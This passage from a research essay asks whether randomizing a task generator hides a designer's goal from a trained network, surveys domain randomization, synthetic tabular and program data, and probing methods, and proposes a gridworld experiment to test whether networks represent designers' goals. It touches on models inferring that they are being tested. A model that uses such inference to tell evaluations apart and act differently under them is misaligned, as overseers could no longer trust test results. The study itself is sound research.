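The generator's code also counts as a setting if somebody wrote it with the goal in mind. A 5,000-byte program could carry up to 40,000 bits, which makes the limit too loose to be useful. For example, Gu, Payani and Ellis (2026), in *PRECOCIAL*, had a language model rewrite a data-generating program over ten rounds, and kept a rewrite only if training on its output improved a network's later performance on a target dataset. The target therefore influenced which programs they kept, even though the programs produce abstract symbols and a check rejects English words.

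### What escapes the limit

A count of the generator's original settings misses several other routes by which a goal can affect the tasks:

- Later changes to the generator. A second choice among 1,024 settings can reveal another 10 bits, and a change to the code can reveal more. OpenAI's robot-hand project, described in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), used an adaptive generator that widened the range of each randomized feature as the hand improved. A rule like this, fixed in advance, only passes on what the settings and the learner's results contain, but those results depend on what the designer counts as success.
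- Filtering of tasks. If a person who knows the goal picks one map from every 1,024 candidates, each pick can reveal up to 10 bits, so the total can grow with the stream. An automatic filter fixed in advance adds only the information in its own settings.
- The reward rule. The robot hand earned 5 points whenever it reached a goal position and lost 20 whenever it dropped the cube. Randomizing friction doesn't hide the fact that dropping the cube is bad.
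- The interface. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, trained networks on the output of random programs. They gave the programs an alphabet of 17 symbols because the tasks they planned to use for testing had 17.
- The choice of domain. According to *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021), developers usually start by building a simulator close to the real environment and calibrating it. They randomize only after that.

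Partial randomization can point to the designer's purpose. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) divides the properties of a scene into relevant ones, such as an object's position, and irrelevant ones, such as its texture. Varying the irrelevant properties teaches a network to ignore them. But an observer who noticed that textures varied while objects kept their shapes could infer that the designer cared about shape.

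### What networks have learned from randomized tasks

Developers built the following systems for performance or generality, not to hide a designer. Their results show how much a network can learn from randomized tasks, but not whether randomization conceals a purpose.

The early successes were in robotics, where simulators make training easier but never quite match reality. Domain randomization varies the simulator so widely that the real world may look like one more variation. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks to locate eight geometric objects on a simulated table, with random lights, camera positions and unrealistic textures. On 480 real webcam images, the average error was about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. But they kept the table's height fixed and placed the simulated camera within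 a few centimetres of a viewpoint that roughly matched the real one.

OpenAI's robot hand also trained entirely in simulation. Its developers proposed that if the environments were too varied to memorize, a network with memory would learn to adapt to each new one, much as in the experiments on task-diversity thresholds. But the hand's training began in a single environment based on measurements of the physical robot.

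The strongest current results come from work on tabular data. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes a network that predicts missing entries in real tables after training only on synthetic ones. To make a table, the generator draws a random graph of causes and effects, assigns random values to the variables without causes, and calculates every other variable from its causes. It then picks some variables as columns and one as the target. The network was trained on more than 8 trillion tokens.

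Its successor, described in Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), ranks first on seven benchmarks, according to the company. On one of them, TabArena, the strongest version beat the best conventional competitor on 96% of test splits. On another, BeyondArena, tuned conventional networks still do better on very large tables and on predictions about later periods or groups missing from the training rows, such as a new hospital.

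These networks represent some hidden causes of their data. *Does TabPFN Understand Causal Structures?* (2025) trained a decoder on the internal activations of an earlier TabPFN model and recovered information about which variables caused which, mostly from the middle layers. But the causal graph is a latent variable of each table and was drawn at random, while the developers' purpose shaped the generator that produced the tables. TabPFN-2.5 had struggled with rapid oscillations, so Prior Labs improved how the generator produced them for the next version. For TabPFN-3.5, the company adjusted the generator towards wide and grouped tables, where earlier models had been weak. None of this work tested whether a network represented that purpose.

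Random programs come closer to a stream with no purpose. Grau-Moya and colleagues generated programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained networks to predict the output symbol by symbol. Larger networks predicted better. Transformers trained on this data became only slightly more accurate on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing strings. So they learned something reusable from random programs, but not much that helped with tasks people had chosen.

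### What the protection costs

Much of a purposeless task stream is useless for training. When Grau-Moya and colleagues sampled some instructions more often than others, instead of sampling them uniformly, the yield of "interesting" programs rose by a factor of 137. They prove that such a sampler can still cover every computable pattern in principle. But somebody has to decide which programs are interesting, and Grau-Moya and colleagues say they would prefer ones relevant to human tasks, which would reintroduce a purpose.

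Selecting data by a general criterion, such as how well it compresses, limits how much the selection reveals about the data's purpose. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, 2026) used grids of symbols that evolve under the rule of a randomly initialized network, and an automatic filter kept only the grids whose compression score fell within one band. However, the best complexity depended on the target. Simpler dynamics helped more with code, while complex ones helped more with mathematics and web text. A designer must therefore know the target to choose the best band, and that choice reveals something about the target.

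The choice of generator can matter a great deal for a particular skill. In Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues' *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), training on balanced brackets raised a small network's accuracy at recalling items from its context from 10% to 98%, while training on the output of a cellular automaton helped with a form of addition. A blinded designer could mix many generators, but less of the training would then go to the useful ones.

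Researchers disagree about how far synthetic data can replace data from the target domain. Lee reports that preliminary training on 164 million synthetic tokens improved later language modelling by up to 6%. Jiang and colleagues found that, after such training, a network needed only 55% of the usual web text to reach the same loss. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, reproduced a gain of 5.4% with cellular automata, but it disappeared when they improved the network's starting weights. With total compute fixed, using part of it on synthetic data never gave a better language model than using all of it on text, even when they had only 100 million tokens of text and had to repeat them.

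That is good evidence against cellular automata as a substitute for text, because Stern and colleagues also improved the model that trained only on text. They didn't test the generators behind the 55% figure. The models in all three studies also finish by training on human text, so the results are weaker evidence about a system that never does.

*PRECOCIAL* gives a rough estimate of how much worse networks perform when the generator isn't tuned to its target. After training on encyclopedia articles, networks that had first trained on the tuned generator's data predicted new articles about 0.05 bits per byte better than networks that had first trained on data from a general, hand-written generator. These networks were tiny, with 0.69 million weights, and the tuned generator's advantage over other generators shrank as training on the target continued. On a block-stacking puzzle, a search without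 access to the task found a program as good as the one found by a search with access. Gu and colleagues' results are therefore some evidence that blinding might reduce performance only slightly, at least when training on the target follows.

### When randomness itself is a clue

Randomization can be conspicuous. A target that is equally likely to be in any of 16 cells, or a camera that never leaves a small box, looks like the work of a program, which somebody must have set up. An observer might also suspect that the designer had something to hide. Suppose the observer initially gives this a probability of 1% and thinks such uniform randomness is 50 times as likely if the designer had something to hide as if not. The probability then rises to about 34%.

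This doesn't contradict the 10-bit limit, because the decision to randomize isn't one of the generator's 1,024 settings. If that decision depends on the goal, it can also reveal information about the goal. Developers could prevent this by randomizing every stream in the same way, whatever its purpose.

A system without concepts of agents probably couldn't use the clue, because it would first need the idea of someone with purposes and some expectation of how such a person makes tasks. A network trained to predict only randomized rooms isn't rewarded for forming either, since the loss is 4 bits per target whether or not somebody is hiding a purpose.

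Random programs don't rule out agents entirely. Grau-Moya and colleagues note that a random program could in principle print the works of Shakespeare, though the chance of sampling one is extremely small. A language model already has concepts of designers and tests from its training text, so a few bits from the settings could let it pick out a familiar purpose, and the randomization might make it more likely to look for one. No experiment has compared the two kinds of system on the same randomized stream.

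## How to test whether a model represents its designer's goals

No published experiment has trained networks on tasks from designers with different goals and then tested whether the networks represent those goals. The experiment proposed below uses programs as the designers, so the experimenter knows every goal exactly and can calculate the best possible predictions in advance.

The experiment needs a standard for success. According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), Harding proposed in 2023 that activations represent a feature only if they carry information about it and the system uses that information for its task. *Use and usability* (2026) makes a similar point about brains, where information that never leaves one area can't help to explain behaviour. This experiment can turn the conditions for a goal-level representation into measurable criteria, with one addition for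 errors:

- Information. A probe can detect the current goal from the network's activations, even on kinds of task that the probe wasn't trained on.
- Use. Changing what the probe detects changes the predictions as the other goal implies.
- Carry-over. The network predicts new kinds of task better when they serve a goal it has met before.
- Error. If the evidence points to the wrong goal, the predictions go wrong in the way that goal implies.

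Harding also wanted a representation to be capable of misrepresenting, a criterion that *Representation in large language models* considers unnecessary. The list includes it because it is easy to test here.

### Tasks that differ only in where the exit goes

Each task is an eight-by-eight map with 16 marked squares. A random generator draws the map and marks the squares, and a designer program then chooses one of the marked squares as the exit. The designer's goal affects only that choice.

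Both goals concern a pupil, another short program that tries to reach the exit. The pupil considers routes of up to three moves, follows the one that ends closest to the exit, and turns left when two are equally good.

- To teach planning, the designer picks an exit that the pupil misses when it looks three moves ahead but would reach if it looked four moves ahead.
- To expose a weakness, the designer picks an exit that the pupil misses whether it looks three or four moves ahead, but would reach with three if it turned right instead of left.

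The generator keeps a map only if four of its 16 marked squares suit teaching, four others suit exposing the weakness and the remaining eight suit neither. It also balances these groups for row, column, distance from the start and number of neighbouring obstacles. A pilot run would have to show that enough random maps meet these conditions.

The network is a transformer trained from random weights, with no text in its training data. It learns to predict each task as a sequence consisting of the map, the exit, the pupil's attempt and a correct route. It processes each batch of twelve tasks, all from one designer with one goal, as a single document.

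The tasks combine three ways of moving (stepping, sliding and jumping), three obstacles (walls, portals and one-way arrows) and two kinds of exit (open and locked), which makes 18 kinds of task. The experimenter reserves the six kinds with arrows for testing. The network still has to learn how the pupil moves among arrows without learning where designers put exits, so separate training batches include arrow maps with randomly placed exits, and the training program leaves those exits out of the loss.

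Each designer also has a style, a favourite border colour that it uses on 70% of its maps. It pursues each goal in half of its batches, so the colour gives no information about the goal.

A second stream of tasks serves as a control. For each kind of task, its designers follow a different arbitrary rule that also allows four of the 16 squares but is unrelated to the pupil. These tasks are as predictable as the others but have no common purpose.

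### How much the loss should fall

The main measurement is the loss on the first arrow exit after eight familiar tasks, before the network has any arrow exits to learn from. If a network spreads a total probability of q evenly over the four squares that suit the goal, its loss is 2 − log2(q) bits.

| What the prediction uses | Probability on the right four squares | Loss in bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
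| Nothing | 25% | 4.0 |
| Leftover surface cues (an invented case) | 33% | 3.6 |
| Both goals, without knowing which one applies | 50% | 3.0 |
| The right goal, applied imperfectly | 80% | 2.3 |
| The right goal, applied fully | 100% | 2.0 |

Representing the goal should lower the loss on new kinds of task by up to 2 bits per exit. Familiar tasks can't show whether a network represents the goal, because a network that had learned a separate pair of rules for every kind of task would predict them equally well. In a two-goal batch, both networks would have a loss of 3 bits on the first exit, which reveals the goal, and 2 bits on each later exit.

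To test for criterion four, the experimenter would show the network eight tasks that expose the weakness and then an arrow map from a teacher. A network that represents goals should predict the wrong four squares, and its loss on the real exit should rise well above 4 bits.

The test compares the model with a table-based predictor that has no goals. For each kind of task, the predictor counts how often exits fall on squares with each combination of simple features, such as distance and neighbouring obstacles. It keeps separate counts for batches that began differently, so that it can track the goal on familiar tasks. It has no counts for arrow maps, so it uses the average over the familiar kinds of task. If the balancing worked, its loss on arrow maps is 4 bits.

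Balancing controls only for the statistics that somebody thought of, as with Kumar and colleagues' matched boards. *Excess Separability* (2026), which deals with a different use of probes, recommends comparing results with the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences alone. Here, that could be a small network that processes only the three-by-three patch around each marked square. If its loss on arrow maps were 3.6 bits, only a loss below that would count as evidence that the model being tested represents the goal.

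### What the rival accounts predict

The base condition has four designers who don't react to the pupil, two goals, twelve familiar kinds of task, ten million tasks and an eight-layer network. The other conditions change one of these at a time:

- one or 16 designers
- designers who react to the pupil
- one goal, shared by all designers
- one or four familiar kinds of task
- one million or 100 million tasks
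- two or 16 layers

Yan and colleagues found that the amount of data per task can explain an apparent effect of task diversity. The experimenter should therefore vary the number of kinds of task twice, once with the total data fixed and once with the data per kind fixed. Two more conditions would have one designer with one goal, one with all twelve familiar kinds of task and the other with just one kind. The experimenter would train ten networks with different starting weights in each condition.

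Four accounts make different predictions:

- Purposes: a network represents the goal whenever designed tasks give it enough to learn from.
- Rules: a network learns a rule for each kind of task and never the goal behind them.
- Inference: a network represents the goal only if it has to work out which of several goals applies.
- Compression: a network represents the goal only if many kinds of task share it, so that one goal is shorter to encode than many rules.

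The table gives the loss each account predicts on the first arrow exit, in bits. Real networks would probably fall somewhere between these values.

| Designers and goals | Familiar kinds | Purposes | Rules | Inference | Compression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One designer, one goal | 12 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| One designer, one goal | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Four designers, one shared goal | 12 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
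| One designer, two goals | 12 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Four or 16 designers, two goals | 12 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Four designers, two goals | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Four reactive designers, two goals | 12 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The compression account predicts that the loss with four familiar kinds will fall between the losses with one and with 12. No account predicts a difference between four and 16 designers, because the designers differ only in border colours. If the loss did change, the network might be tying goals to individual designers.

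One fixed designer with one goal is the critical case, because it separates inference from compression. The goal never varies, so there is no second goal for a probe to compare it with or for an intervention to swap in. The arrow exits still provide a test, and a method from Vafa and colleagues provides another. They fine-tuned a trained network on many small artificial datasets and checked how it extended each one to new inputs. Here, the experimenter would fine-tune copies of the network on a few dozen arrow exits, labelled 0 or 1 according to whether they suit teaching, with the labels reversed for half of the copies. If the original training had organised exits by this goal, these copies should extend their labels to new arrow maps more accurately than copies of a network trained on the control stream.

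Reactive designers allow a stricter test. In training, pupils look two, three or four moves ahead, and a reactive designer always picks an exit that needs one move more than the pupil can look ahead. Fixed designers face the same pupils but always place exits for the three-move pupil. The test then uses a pupil that looks five moves ahead, which never appeared in training. A network would put the exit in the wrong place if it had learned "needs four moves" rather than "just beyond this pupil". However, a network could encode even the second rule without any notion of teaching.

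If the purposes account is right, more data and larger networks should bring the arrow loss closer to 2 bits. If the rules account is right, they should improve performance only on the familiar tasks. If the compression account is right, a larger network could do worse on arrows, because it has room for twelve separate rules.

Experiments on small networks could be misleading, though. In *Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026), each symbol hid a pair of independent parts. After 1,024 symbols, two-layer networks had 0.13 to 0.14 bits more loss than a predictor that knew the source, slightly worse than the 0.12 of a table-like method that ignored the pairs. Eight-layer networks with more training reached 0.040, close to the ideal 0.038. Feder and Urbanke also calculated in advance how networks should respond to unfamiliar sources. In one test they predicted 2.24 bits of extra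 loss and measured 2.31, so predictions of this kind can be precise enough for an experiment to show that they are wrong.

### A probe that learns the goal itself

In the conditions with two goals, the experimenter trains two probes on familiar tasks, one to identify the goal and one to identify the designer, and tests both on arrow maps. Chance accuracy is 50% for the goal and, with four designers, 25% for the designer.

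The goal probe trains on labelled examples, so a flexible one could work out the goal from the maps and exits even if the network never had. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a check for this. They trained probes to identify parts of speech, then trained the same kind of probe on a control task in which every word had a random but fixed label. Only memorising could solve the control task. They call the difference in accuracy selectivity:

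| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good until one compares them with their controls.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to groups of activations, with two controls that suit this experiment. The first assigns a random label to each combination of designer and kind of task, so a probe can predict the label only by recognising the source. The second shuffles the real goal labels among batches with the same designer and kind of task.

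A weakness of random labels is that they rely on the assumption that a network can't already encode the information in a control task, which *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions. A network trained on designed tasks may well encode who made them. If it does, high accuracy on the source labels depends partly on what the network encodes and not only on what the probe learns.

It also helps to compare the main network with an untrained network and with networks trained on the control stream. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) shows why the second comparison matters. A language model wrote text under eight hidden influences that followed each other in a ring, and small networks trained on the text. A probe on the main network explained 49% of the variance in an ideal observer's beliefs about the current influence. A probe on a network trained on text where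 the same influences followed each other in no particular order still explained 41%, so most of the score didn't depend on the ring order.

I would use only linear probes. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, an unrestricted mapping can align any algorithm with any network. In its experiments, alignment was nearly perfect even for networks with random weights.

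Format can also fool a linear probe. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026), a probe meant to recognise tests misclassified 94.5% of ordinary requests rewritten in a test's format. Training on pairs that separated format from context reduced the error rate to 7.2%. Crossing designers with goals similarly separates the designer from the goal. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) recommends reporting how well a probe identifies the source alongside its accuracy on the property of interest, which is why we include the designer probe.

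### Information that the network doesn't use

A goal that passes all of these controls may still have no effect on the model's predictions. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, studied a small transformer whose ideal beliefs they could calculate exactly. An ordinary least-squares probe recovered those beliefs almost perfectly, yet changing the activations along the probe's directions had practically no effect on the output. Over 90% of the probe's squared weight lay on a single direction in which the activations hardly varied.

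Fitting the probe by ridge regression largely solved the problem. Ridge regression penalizes large weights, and Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the size of the penalty by how well interventions work. To avoid circular evidence, the experimenter should choose the penalty size on familiar tasks and run the real test on arrow maps.

The intervention takes two batches, one from each goal. If v is the goal probe's direction, scaled to length one, the experimenter changes the teaching batch's activations a_teach by

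Δa = (v·a_expose − v·a_teach) v.

This replaces only the part of the activations that lies along v. The predicted exit should move from the four teaching squares to the four squares that expose the weakness, and the predicted border colour should stay the same. An intervention on the designer probe should change the predicted border colour and leave the predicted exit the same.

*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) is a good precedent. They trained transformers on sequences from two programs that respond to each other, and found a separate representation of each program's hidden state. Replacing one of these representations closed about 98% of the gap to the exact Bayesian prediction, although some other processes were harder to steer. They also proved that any two-part sequence can be described as two interacting agents, so finding "a designer" and "a pupil" inside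 a network would not show that the network represents either as having goals.

Deleting the direction is a weaker test than swapping it. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) deleted a probe's direction and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe was about as accurate as the old one, so the size of the deletion's effect could not show whether the network needed the information. Removing directions until no linear probe beat chance was a clearer test. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy, while removing the same number of random directions reduced accuracy by less than 3%.

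Several other checks apply to the swap:

- Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, use separate probes to measure completeness (how fully an edit changes its target) and selectivity (how little it changes anything else). This selectivity is not Hewitt and Liang's. An edit that scored 0.9 for completeness and 0.6 for selectivity would have a reliability of 0.72, the harmonic mean. None of the methods they tested was reliable in every layer.
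- Copying the network's whole state gives an upper reference. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, cite a learned direction for sentiment that scored 109.8% where copying the whole state scored 100%. They trace most of such excesses to training objectives that reward larger effects, so a bigger effect isn't better evidence.
- An edit can give the right answer through a route that the network never normally uses. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such routes in four language models. Measures of how unusual the edited activations looked often failed to detect them. Limiting later neurons to their normal ranges worked much better, except when the planted route stayed within those ranges.
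- An edit that seems harmless on some inputs can change behaviour on others. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) therefore recommends testing it in several contexts, which here means every kind of arrow map.

The intervention is worth running even if the probe fails. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in the image networks it tested, some middle-layer activations affected the predicted number of objects even though a probe could barely detect that number in them. In the final layers, a probe could detect the number in some activations that had little effect on the prediction.

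### What a null result would exclude

Suppose the ten networks in the base condition average 3.98 bits on the first arrow exit, with a standard deviation of 0.15 bits, and the table-based predictor scores 4. The 95% confidence interval for the average is then about 3.87 to 4.09 bits. A network that applied the goal fully on one arrow map in ten and guessed on the rest would average 3.8 bits, which is below this interval. The result would rule out even this occasional use of the goal as the typical outcome of such training.

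This holds only if the networks could apply the goal to arrow maps. They should predict the pupil's attempts on arrow maps accurately, since both goals depend on what the pupil does. Another set of networks should train with the arrow exits included in the loss. If these networks couldn't get close to 2 bits, the null result would show only that the task was too hard.

Even if both checks pass, a network might represent the goal in a form specific to the familiar kinds of task, or store it without applying it to arrows. The result might also be different with larger networks, a hundred kinds of task, or human designers, whose goals usually influence far more than the position of an exit.
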